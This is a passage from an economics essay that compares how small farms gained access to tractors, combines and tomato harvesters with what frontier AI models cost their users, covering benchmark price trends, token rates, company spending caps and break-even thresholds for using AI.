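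The economist Sally Clarke put the Corn Belt threshold at 100 acres in 1929 and found that only about half of the farms above it had a tractor. She blamed a shortage of credit, which New Deal programmes then relieved. Gross (2017) doubts this in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, partly because of a comparison that White made. Around 80% of Midwestern farms had a car in the 1920s, often bought for cash, but only 25% had a tractor. Ford and International Harvester offered loans to tractor buyers. The shortage of credit must have stopped some farmers, but it probably did not stop most of those who had just bought a car.

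### How common custom work was

Farmers often hired tractors, though much of the literature on tractor thresholds assumed that hardly anyone did. Records that Olmstead and Rhode collected show that in 1905–09, custom work made up about 44% of the ploughing that farmers in the western United States and Canada did with gasoline tractors, and over half of the ploughing they did with steam tractors. In studies covering 1915 to 1922, 40% or more of tractors did at least some custom work, though this doesn't measure how many acres they worked for other people. Owners with small farms were far more likely to take on custom work, as expected, since they had the most fixed cost left to cover.

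By 1940 roughly a quarter of the farms in a national sample had no tractor, horse or mule, a larger share than in the 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode think many of these farms relied on contractors. That seems likely, although farms without their own tractor or animals were most common among those with the smallest output, and some probably did very little field work.

Custom work did not stop American farms from consolidating. Around 1900, travelling crews brought harvesting machines to grain farmers who had too little land or money to own them. As farms grew, the larger ones bought machines, and demand for the crews fell substantially, according to the histories that Lu and colleagues cite. Hiring gave a small farmer about the same cost per acre as a larger neighbour, but no more land. It freed some of his time, which he could spend on additional land or a job in town. If he chose the job, the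 neighbour might still end up with his land.

The third link in the forecast, that small users cannot share the tool, was mostly false for American farms, but farms still consolidated. This weakens the idea that the price of machines drove small farmers out. It also suggests that cheap access to AI may not be enough to keep small firms in business.

### Combines that follow the harvest across China

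The average Chinese farm is about half a hectare, or a little over an acre, which is far too small to justify owning a combine harvester, a machine that cuts and threshes grain in one pass. Yet Zhang, Yang and Reardon report in *Mechanization Outsourcing Clusters and Division of Labor in Chinese Agriculture* that 74% of the rice farmers they surveyed used a combine in 2012, up from 52% in 2008, and that 99% of those who used one hired it. Several agricultural economists had expected that China would have to merge its farms before it could mechanise the harvest.

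Many of the machines come from a few places that specialise in the business. One is Peixian, a county in Jiangsu province with about 2,100 combines, more than 1,000 of which travel to other regions to harvest. The county's agricultural machinery bureau organised the first trips in 1998, with nearly 50 combines and a deputy director in charge. Operators later formed their own groups, typically of about ten combines and 40 people. Travelling together let them share spare parts and deter gangs who might extort money from a lone driver. Some groups paid a scout on a motorcycle to look for the next customers.

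Zhang and colleagues interviewed 124 members of the county's machinery cooperatives. A combine harvested 133 hectares a year on average, enough to cover more than 250 farms. Its owner earned about $14,300 a year, seven times the average rural income per person in the province. A rice combine cost between $11,000 and $25,000, so even an expensive one cost less than two years of the owner's earnings.

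As before, the smallest acreage that can support a combine is its yearly fixed cost divided by the difference, per acre, between the cost of hand harvesting and the machine's running cost. When wages rise, this difference grows and the combine needs fewer customers. After 2003, Chinese wages rose by more than 10% a year, and the combine-hire business grew rapidly.

From 2004 the Chinese government helped a good deal by subsidising farm machinery and letting trucks carrying combines use toll roads for free. Government policy also partly explains why the farms stayed small, since Chinese farmers could not sell their land and for years faced limits on renting it out. China shows that tiny farms can use very large machines, but it is weaker evidence that they would have survived an open land market.

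Bangladesh did much the same with a smaller machine, the power tiller, which is usually driven by a two-wheeled tractor. Farmers there used tractors or power tillers on 30% of the cultivated area in the mid-1990s and 95% in 2015, according to *Agricultural Mechanization and South-South Knowledge Exchange* (Takeshima, 2016). But *Factors associated with small-scale agricultural machinery adoption in Bangladesh* (Mottaleb, Krupnik and Erenstein, 2016) found that only 0.45% of 814,058 rural households sampled from the 2008 farm census owned a power tiller. In a smaller survey, 72% of farmers regularly paid to use one.

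The tillers became affordable partly because a cyclone in November 1988 killed a large share of the country's draught animals, and the government needed replacements in time for the next rice crop. It dropped most import taxes on small tractors and abolished a standards committee that had steered importers towards expensive Japanese models, and cheap Chinese ones came in. Households that own machines tend to have more land and livestock than their customers, and ownership is more common where credit, electricity and roads are better. Renting out machines spreads their use widely, but the income goes to people who were already better off.

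### Smaller tractors that did more jobs

Between 1910 and 1940, American tractor makers lowered the threshold by changing the machine. The Fordson of 1917 was cheap, which reduces F in the formula, and farmers could hitch it to ploughs they already had. By the early 1920s it accounted for three-quarters of tractor sales.

But the Fordson sat too low to drive through a field of growing corn. A 1922 study that Gross cites found that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field work on common grains but only 38% on row crops such as corn. It also found that a corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining jobs, while five or six horses could run the whole farm without one. Because a tractor saved him almost nothing, his farm was too small to justify buying one at nearly any price.

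In 1919 International Harvester started work on a tractor for both kinds of crop. Two years later its executives voted to stop paying for the project, but it continued with money that the company's president had set aside. The company built 214 prototypes of the tractor, called the Farmall, in 1924 and began selling it in 1925. The Farmall could plough, cultivate between rows and drive a harvester, so a corn farmer could get rid of most of his horses. If that doubled the saving in the earlier example from $2 to $4 an acre, the threshold would fall from 300 to 150 acres at the same tractor price. John Deere brought out a similar model in 1928. Among the four largest makers, these general-purpose models rose from about a sixth of production in 1925–30 to more than four-fifths in 1931–40.

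Gross tested whether tractors spread as they became useful for more crops, using census figures for more than a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat was associated with a 0.4 percentage point rise in the share of farms with a tractor. Farmland in corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and the corn counties caught up. The result held after he controlled for farm size, credit, distance from dealers and New Deal spending. Farmers in wheat counties were also much more likely in 1940 to be using a tractor built before 1930, as expected if they had bought early and not replaced it.

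In Iowa in 1940, 55% of farms had a tractor but at most about 10% had a mechanical corn harvester, which needs a tractor to run, so corn farmers were probably not waiting for harvesters before buying tractors. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as quickly in corn country as in wheat country, the number of Midwestern farms with tractors in 1930 would have been about a quarter higher. His evidence is strong because the same farmers, in the same counties, changed their behaviour when the machine changed.

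Manuelli and Seshadri (2013), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, explain the slow spread of the tractor without a farm-size threshold. In their model, farmers can rent tractors and every other input in any amount, so no farm is too small to use a tractor. Each year they choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labour and land at current prices. Given actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, the model closely matches the actual number of tractors, including the slow start.

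In Manuelli and Seshadri's account, low farm wages and the poor quality of early tractors held back adoption. Horses need far more labour than tractors do, so low wages favoured horses. Farm wages stayed flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled only in the 1940s. Their index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the real price of the average tractor rose only modestly. The model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and the shortfall is much larger if quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

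The fit is less impressive than it looks because Manuelli and Seshadri chose their parameters to match the number of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity each year to match total output. Only the path between the two dates tests the theory. They also find that horse prices hardly mattered, which conflicts with Olmstead and Rhode's view that cheap horses delayed the tractor.

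Gross objects that a single national figure for tractor quality hides regional differences in the 1920s, when the same tractor was very useful in Kansas and nearly useless in Iowa. He is right about the 1920s, but better design and higher wages are compatible explanations. Better design made the tractor worth using on more farms, and higher wages then made it worth using sooner. Under either explanation, a farmer did not have to wait until his farm was big enough.

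### Everyone needs the machine in the same week

Hiring machines works badly when all the customers need one at the same time. Suppose the $600 machine from the first example can harvest 20 acres a day and the local harvest lasts ten days. It can cover only 200 acres a year, however many neighbours want to hire it. It must cover 300 to pay for itself, so nobody will offer it for hire.

Zhang and colleagues make the same point about cooperatives. If a group of farmers buys a combine together, it still stands idle after the local harvest, so the group's cost per hectare is no lower than that of a single owner who hires it out locally. The Peixian owners avoid this because grain ripens at different times across China, and their combines can follow the harvest for up to eight months a year. A small country with one harvest season could not support the same business, and neither could hilly land.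 In China, a larger share of maize than of wheat is grown on slopes, and only 28% of maize farmers harvested by machine in 2012, compared with 86% of wheat farmers, though a lack of suitable combines also held maize farmers back.

Even where someone offers the service, a customer may have to wait. An 1853 catalogue for a mowing machine quoted an owner in Seneca, New York, who boasted that he had "from five to ten persons after me to mow" every day. While the last of them waited, the hay got older and the weather could turn. Lu and colleagues model this as a gain in output that only owners receive, because they don't have to wait at the busiest time or when prices are high. With that gain, buying makes sense on smaller farms than the fee alone would suggest.

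Qing, Chen and colleagues studied farms in northern China in 2013 and 2015 and found that hired machine services raised productivity by replacing labour, but that the benefit may be smaller for farms with no equipment of their own.

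## What frontier AI costs its users

Anyone who pays for a frontier model by the token is renting a machine, so the cost depends on the rental rate. That rate can look close to zero if a writer quotes only the price of a fixed level of capability, or prohibitively high if the writer quotes only the price of frontier models.

### The falling price of a given score

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks, to measure what models can do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses three. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. The AIME problems come from mock versions of an American school mathematics competition. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software.

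For each model, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the cheapest price on offer at the time. They took the prices, which run from April 2024 to November 2025, from archived copies of a price-comparison website. A model that reasons at great length therefore counts as expensive even if its tokens are cheap. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

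*Price* is the cost of running the whole benchmark once, *score* is the share of right answers and *t* is time in years. A rise from 50% to 75% counts as much as a rise from 75% to 90%, since the last points are usually the hardest to gain. β₂ measures how the cost of reaching the same score changes in a year. On GPQA-Diamond it is about −1.67, which means the cost falls by a factor of about 5.3 (e to the power 1.67) each year. A run that cost $10 would cost about $1.90 a year later.

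The main estimates cover only the best-value models, which leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% confidence range | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

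A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the software result is consistent with no fall in price. That result is based on only 13 price points, compared with 53 for GPQA-Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded some price rises that happened when cheap hosting companies stopped offering old models, which may make prices seem to have fallen slightly faster than they did.

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices, about 1.4-fold a year by the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, similarly estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. To separate the effect of better methods from that of shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can host these models, so they sell for little more than they cost to run. Their prices fell about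 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Dividing by the gain from chips leaves about 3.2-fold a year for better methods, such as training a small model to imitate a large one.

### Why estimates of the fall disagree

Epoch AI's own estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in January 2025 at 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, over six times the average pace, so it is a poor guide to what most users will save.

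The estimates disagree partly because they cover different mixes of subjects. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. The age of the capability matters even more. The price of a newly reached score fell 75-fold a year, and two years later the price of the same score was falling 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted models by score, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up.

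Cost estimates also depend on whether researchers measure the price of tokens or of finished work. An earlier Epoch AI study found that token prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but reasoning models use so many tokens that the total bill can still be large. The price per token can also rise while the cost of finished work falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, so the newer model's price per token was nearly three times as high.

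The slowest estimated price declines come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Following each model's own price from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a fall of only about 10% a year. That method misses most of the change because AI companies usually release a better model instead of cutting the price of an old one. Adjusting for quality gives a fall of about 52% a year. However, the price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than tokens got cheaper.

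Zhu's index covers the whole market and not only the bargains, which probably accounts for much of the gap between twofold and 13-fold. The choice of benchmarks also matters. When Zhu dropped those whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of decline shifted by about two-thirds. For a customer who always looks for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, a price decline of 5- to 10-fold a year seems a fair working figure. Customers who stay with one supplier, or whose work is very unlike the benchmarks, will probably see smaller declines.

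These figures are all prices, which can be lower than the cost of providing the service. In a comment on the 13-fold estimate, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in price may come from a subsidy that could end.

### The rising price of the best model

On the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of reaching a given score fell, but the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Record-holding models were larger and reasoned for longer. If inference gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much of it, the best available result costs 10 times as much as before.

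Progress depended more on higher spending in some subjects than in others. Holding the cost of a run fixed roughly halves the rate at which scores improved on GPQA-Diamond, but lowers it by less than a fifth on the mathematics and software benchmarks, so most of the progress on those would have reached users with fixed budgets. The 3- to 18-fold range is uncertain because few models set records, seven on GPQA-Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks.

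Launches in 2026 mostly fit the pattern, though with smaller jumps. The Decoder reports that running a full set of tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940, twice as much as on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and compares their prices. The firm gave both models the same score on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. On coding, Astra used a third as many tokens, so it cost about the same per task, and it scored two points higher.

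That comparison made Astra look like a poor purchase for general work. Four weeks later, the firm's figures put Astra six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because the firm had changed its tests in between. By then Astra cost $3.26 per task, about 64% more than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.99. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* adds that GPT-5.6 Sol was on a promotional discount at the time, which exaggerates the jump in token prices.

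Together, the two trends widen the price gap between the newest performance and last year's. If the best result costs $1 today, then at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, next year's best result will cost $3 to $18, and today's will cost 10 to 20 cents. A user who insists on the newest level will then pay 15 to 180 times as much as one who accepts a level a year old. The extremes combine different benchmarks, so the true range is probably narrower. Still, this is the development Karpathy warned about, and Gundlach and colleagues also worry that access to the best models may be limited to a smaller group of users with large budgets.

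### Prices and plans in late 2026

The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost the same per token in November 2026.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

A job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000, including the model's reasoning, costs $2.40 on Astra, 60 cents on Sol and 3 cents on Luna. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, describes Luna, the bottom of OpenAI's range, as suited to common tasks that need less intelligence.

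Both top models cost 20% less than the versions they replaced. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives Fable 5.1's rates as $10 and $50 per million input and output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra cost the same. OpenAI also made a less visible cut to its rate for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed. That cut probably matters more to people who run agents, because an agent has to reread the record of its earlier steps at each new step. An agent that takes 50 steps and rereads 100,000 tokens each time rereads 5 million tokens in total. On GPT-6.2 Astra, that rereading costs $40 at the full rate and $2 at the cached rate of $0.40 per million. On GPT-6 Astra, it cost $5 at the cached rate of $1.00 per million.

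The price of a fixed capability fell especially fast that autumn. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, eleven weeks after Astra came out. If Astra still cost $3.26 per task, as it did in September, the same task would cost about 50 cents on Sol. Sol's token price is a fifth of Astra's, so the rest of the saving must come from fewer tokens or cheaper cached input.

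Models with the same average score can perform differently on particular jobs. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower on coding than the previous Sol, largely because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers to questions about software. A firm that switched to save 85% might get worse results on its own work.

For people who pay for a plan instead of tokens, the plan determines which models they can use. Fable 5.2 comes with Anthropic's paid Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. In July 2026, OpenAI gave users on its Free and Go plans the mid-range model Terra in its work and coding tools, while Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users could choose between models. Plans also have usage limits, so subscribers who run long jobs can use up their allowance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and Sol for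 everyday work.

Customers can also pay for speed. On OpenAI's price list, a faster mode of GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice the standard rate. An "Ultrafast" mode costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027, when output will cost $240 per million tokens. Customers who can wait up to eight hours get 40% off. Farmers who hired a mower had to wait their turn at haymaking, but AI customers can pay for a shorter wait. The list has no higher rate for small customers, although large ones may well negotiate discounts.

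### What heavy use costs a company

Small rates add up to large bills when employees run agents all day. The Chinese business columnist 江瀚视野 (2026), in *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*, relays reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in about four months, after encouraging employees to use AI and ranking them on a leaderboard. It then set a separate limit of $1,500 a month per employee for each AI coding tool, such as Claude Code or Cursor, though employees can ask for more.

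An employee who reached the limit on one tool all year would spend $18,000, or $9 for each of 2,000 working hours. This is a maximum, not an average, but the limit shows that a company worth many billions of dollars found the cost of unlimited use worth controlling. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T were also capping staff use by June 2026.

*Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that the consulting firm had limited employees to $29 a month, when some had been spending as much as $1,000. Accenture denied having set a firm limit. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes Accenture's leaked memo as setting a central allowance of $29 per person, with approved spending above that charged to a specific project's budget. If so, the firm still pays for expensive use when a client's project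 can justify it.

These caps are weak evidence that frontier AI is becoming unaffordable. In August, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) found that Uber was spending less while using more, which suggests that much of the first bill came from waste or from using expensive models for easy jobs. The caps also provide little evidence about whether costs favor large firms. A small firm with ten programmers at Uber's limit would spend $180,000 a year per tool, but its cost per programmer would be the same as Uber's. However, Uber could survive the mistake of spending a year's budget in four months more easily than a small firm could.

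### The dispute over lasting costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the best-known argument that the cost of using frontier models will be a lasting burden. It concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to success. In Epoch AI's account of the argument, this training helps mainly by teaching a model to use longer reasoning well, so users benefit only if they pay for more inference. A company can spread the one-time cost of training over all its customers, but each job adds a new inference cost.

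Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning needs a much larger increase in compute than inference does to produce the same improvement. The estimate comes from charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics problems from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so matching inference would take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much training. If the estimate is right, companies will find it cheaper to let models think for longer, and customers will keep paying for that thinking.

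Epoch AI accepts that the newest capabilities are expensive at first but doubts that they will stay expensive. If the first model able to do some complex job costs $50,000 to run, a tenfold price drop each year would bring that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord's related work on the cost of long tasks covered only models that were the best available when they were released, so it could not measure this decline. Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000 figure is weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axis of its chart and the slopes come from a handful of points. Better training methods could also change the slopes. In one comparison, a newer method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from extra computing as an older one.

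Epoch AI gives some reasons to doubt its own argument. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so real work may be getting cheaper more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. Models below a certain size probably also cannot be capable agents, however well a company trains them.

Ord and Epoch AI disagree more about how much users lose by waiting than about prices. A hospital that wants AI to summarise records can wait a year and pay a tenth as much, but a trading firm or software company racing its rivals may not be able to wait. AI can concentrate business among the firms that can pay early only if they gain something in that year, such as customers or data, that they keep after everyone else can afford the same model. Otherwise, the high launch price mostly buys earlier access.

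Both prices mean little until compared with the cost of employing a person. On tasks that models can solve, Woodruff estimates that they cost about 3% as much as people. Prices could therefore rise 33-fold before a person became cheaper. If the work stayed the same, that would take a little over three years with the frontier price rising threefold a year, or about 15 months at 18-fold a year. In practice it would take longer, because each new frontier model also does harder work, for which people charge more.

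The 3% figure applies only if the model can solve the task, which a customer often learns only after paying for the attempt and checking the result. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. In a hypothetical case, a task costs $100 when a person does it and $3 when a model tries it. If someone spends $20 of time checking each result and has to redo half of them from scratch, the average cost is 3 + 20 + 50, or $73. The saving is then 27% instead of 97%, and cutting the model's price tenfold would save less than $3 more per task.

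### The threshold for using AI

Users who pay by the token avoid the cost of building a model, just as farmers who hire a tractor avoid the cost of buying one. But a firm using a model to handle invoices or insurance claims still has to connect the model to its records, test it, and teach staff what to do when it fails. This setup costs about the same whether the firm handles a thousand claims or a million.

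In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $50,000 to set up an AI system, and each task the system completes is worth $6 to the firm. If the model costs $1 per task, the firm gains $5 each time and recovers the setup cost after 10,000 tasks. If the price falls to 10 cents, the firm gains $5.90 per task and breaks even after about 8,500. Even with a free model, it would need about 8,300. The tenfold price cut lowers the break-even point by only 15%, because the price was already small compared with the value of the task.

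A rise in price has a larger effect. At $3 per task the threshold rises to about 16,700, at $5 it is 50,000, and above $6 the system is not worth using for a firm of any size. The high price of frontier models therefore matters most for work where a task costs close to what its result is worth. For that work, the firms with the most valuable tasks can use the models, and they are not necessarily the largest firms.

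Cutting the setup cost lowers the threshold much more than cutting the price per task. If AI agents could do half of the connecting and testing, the threshold would halve to about 4,200 tasks at the 10-cent price. The tractor comparison also leaves out how quickly AI changes. A tractor's fixed cost recurred every year, whereas the $50,000 is a single payment, but only if the system keeps working. OpenAI replaced one model a week after releasing it, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). If retesting after such changes costs the firm $10,000 a year, it needs about 1,700 tasks a year to cover the retesting, on top of those that cover the original setup.

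Small firms can avoid paying the full setup cost the way small farmers avoided buying a combine, by paying someone who spreads the cost over many customers. Suppose a software company builds the claims system once and sells it to 20 small insurers, each paying $2,500 of the $50,000. At 10 cents per task, each insurer breaks even after about 420 tasks. This depends on the insurers' records being similar enough for one system to fit them all, and on the software company passing on the saving instead of keeping most of it.

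## Tenants and small growers displaced by machines

Small farmers could hire machines they could not afford to buy, but some machines arrived together with a sudden loss of farms and livelihoods. The best-known cases are tomatoes in California, cotton in the American South and tractors in Pakistan. In each case a government decision came at about the same time as the machine, so it takes some care to work out how much of the loss the machine caused.

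### The tomato harvester and the end of cheap labour

In 1949 plant breeder Jack Hanna and engineer Coby Lorenzen, both at the University of California, Davis, began work on a machine to pick tomatoes for canning. Their harvester cut the whole plant, shook off the fruit and carried it past a crew who rode on the machine and threw out the bad tomatoes. The main obstacle was the tomato, which tended to burst or stay on the vine. According to de la Peña (2013), colleagues found the repeated failures funny until 1959, when the pair finally had a thick-skinned, oval variety that survived the machine. Growers took little interest for most of the 1950s, and in 1956 their association gave Hanna $1,000.

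California's tomato growers had little need of a harvesting machine while labour was cheap. Under the Bracero Program, which ran from 1942 to 1964, the US government admitted Mexican men on short contracts to do farm work. In 1964 they were 89% of California's tomato pickers at the peak of the harvest. The programme ended that year, and wages in the tomato harvest rose 26% by the next year. Machine harvesting saved growers between $5.41 and $7.47 a ton, after the cost of the machine and 6% interest. This was partly because a machine needed one pass through a field, while hand pickers needed three to six. De la Peña counts about 60 harvesters in California in 1963 and more than 1,450 in 1968.

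| Year | Share picked by machine | Output, million tons | Harvest work, thousand worker-weeks | Worker-weeks per thousand tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 3.5% | 3.0 | 379 | 126 |
| 1966 | 70% | 3.1 | 289 | 92 |
| 1968 | 92% | 4.9 | 293 | 60 |
| 1970 | 100% | 3.4 | 155 | 46 |
| 1975 | 100% | 7.3 | 253 | 35 |

Between 1964 and 1970, the labour needed to harvest a ton fell by 63%. Output then more than doubled by 1975, which brought back some of the work, but total harvest labour was still about a third below its 1964 level.

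The amount of harvest work fell by about 45% between 1964 and 1972, which seems milder than the 32,000 lost jobs usually cited. That figure matches the difference between the 50,000 people Friedland and Barton (1975) count in the hand harvest of 1964 and the 18,000 they count in the machine harvest of 1972, a fall of 64%. Work fell less than the number of workers because the average worker was employed for longer. Dividing the worker-weeks by the headcounts gives about seven and a half weeks per person in 1964 and eleven and a half in 1972.

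Most of the workers who left the fields were braceros, whom the government would have stopped admitting with or without the harvester. The harvester mainly hurt workers who might have taken over those jobs at higher pay. About 80% of the new sorting crews were women, who earned around 20% less than hand pickers while both methods were in use. In an econometric model of the industry, run with and without the harvester, new jobs in canneries and tomato assembly made up for much of the lost harvest work. But few field workers were likely to get the cannery jobs, which were better paid and often unionised.

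A decade later, growers again responded to higher wages with machines. After strikes in 1974 raised pay by 50 cents an hour, they bought electronic sorters, which pick out bad fruit with an electric eye. The sorters handled 19% of the crop in 1976 and 35% in 1977, and eliminated an estimated 12,000 to 14,000 jobs. This time there was no boom in canning to offset the losses.

### How many tomato growers left

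The number of growers who gave up is uncertain. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, reports a fall from about 4,000 to about 600, which Butterick repeats. UC Davis reports that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years of the machine's release, and calls this 82%, although it is 89%. But a University of California count from 1964 lists only 1,072 growers of canning tomatoes. By 1975 there were 845, with an average of 354 acres each.

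These counts of growers probably cover different people, and some may include anyone who grew a few acres in a good year. If they were all accurate counts of the same group, about three-quarters of the 4,000 growers would have left before the harvester picked even 4% of the crop. On the lower counts, the number of growers fell by only a fifth, while the average acreage rose from about 130 to 354.

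De la Peña writes that most of the farmers who grew tomatoes in 1960 were out of the business by 1967. That can be true even if the total number of growers fell by only a fifth, since new and larger growers around Fresno replaced many who left further north. Growers who left tomatoes did not necessarily leave farming, since many planted the crop only in some years and tomato growers usually also raised sugar beets.

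Small growers did have trouble with the machine's size. Each of the first harvesters could cover about 100 acres in a season, but 65% of growers had less than that in 1964. The machines cost $50,000 to $200,000 and broke down often in the early years. Growers had to relearn irrigation, spacing and weed control so that a whole field would ripen at once. Ernst Blackwelder, who built the first commercial harvesters, thought farmers failed because they couldn't learn to "grow for the machine".

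Canners probably mattered as much as the price did. Nearly every grower sold under a contract that specified the seed, so growers could not switch to machine-picked tomatoes until the canners agreed to take them. Some canners then bought harvesters and leased them to their growers, while others sought new, large growers who could buy their own. Custom work would not have helped a small grower whose canner preferred to deal with a big one. The new growing areas in the south of the Central Valley also had flat land and heavily subsidised irrigation water. Olmstead and Rhode, in *A History of California Agriculture*, argue more generally that government decisions about land, water, technology and labour shaped outcomes in the state far more than people commonly realise.

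### Weighing the gains and Winner's argument

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, compared what society gained from the harvester with what universities and companies had spent developing it. The gross return was about 1,000%, or roughly ten dollars for every dollar of research. The return was still highly favourable after they subtracted the displaced workers' lost wages, as if someone had compensated them. In fact, the pickers received no compensation, and they never demanded any because they had no union.

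The calculation shows that the winners could have paid the losers and still come out ahead, not that everyone was better off. It also depends on what would have happened without the harvester. Production might have moved abroad, as it did for white asparagus, another Californian crop that relied on braceros. Engineers built an asparagus harvester, but growers never adopted it. In 1964 the United States supplied 76% of West Germany's imports of canned asparagus and Taiwan supplied 1%. By 1971 Taiwan supplied 95% and the United States less than 1%. Many people in the 1960s expected tomatoes to move to Mexico in the same way. If they were right, the harvester saved jobs as well as destroying them. The move would probably have been slower and less complete than it was for asparagus, because canning tomatoes depended more on machinery and less on cheap labour.

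Winner's objection is about who shaped the research. He argued that university science, engineering and corporate profit had reinforced each other for so long that new machines tended to suit large growers, and that people who complained then looked like enemies of progress. He did not think anyone had plotted against small growers or farm workers.

Winner discussed the harvester among technical arrangements whose design and use people could have chosen differently. He kept the label "inherently political", for technologies that more or less require a particular social order, for cases such as the atomic bomb. Butterick applies that label to the harvester, but Winner's classification fits the evidence better. Tomato farmers in Ohio didn't adopt the machine for years, partly because their farms were too small. They changed only when their workers went on strike and the canner that bought their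 crop forced them to mechanise through its contracts.

Critics have challenged Winner from opposite directions. Zielinski argues in *Do Tomatoes (Still) Have Politics?* that the politics were more intentional than Winner allowed and had deep links to racism. De la Peña's history of the machine makes its inventors look less calculating. Hanna and Lorenzen worked for years with limited funds and little encouragement from the industry, and she thinks solving the puzzle and being seen as innovators mattered to them as much as the practical aims. Both accounts could be right, since the motives of two inventors in 1949 do little to explain why growers and canners rushed to buy their machine in 1965.

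In Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*, a University of California vice-president admits that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying the effects of the university's own research. The California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers, and a number of farm workers took the dispute to court in 1979. A trial judge agreed with them in part and ordered the university to set up a process that would give the small family farmer primary consideration when it spent federal research money. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* quotes the university's lawyer warning that the order could intrude on academic freedom.

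The university won on appeal. Low (1989), in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, held that the Hatch Act of 1887, the law behind the funding, required no such process. He also noted that the trial court had never found that the research harmed small farmers. Ten years of litigation therefore left open whether the university's harvester had driven small growers out.

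### Cotton, crop payments and the sharecropper

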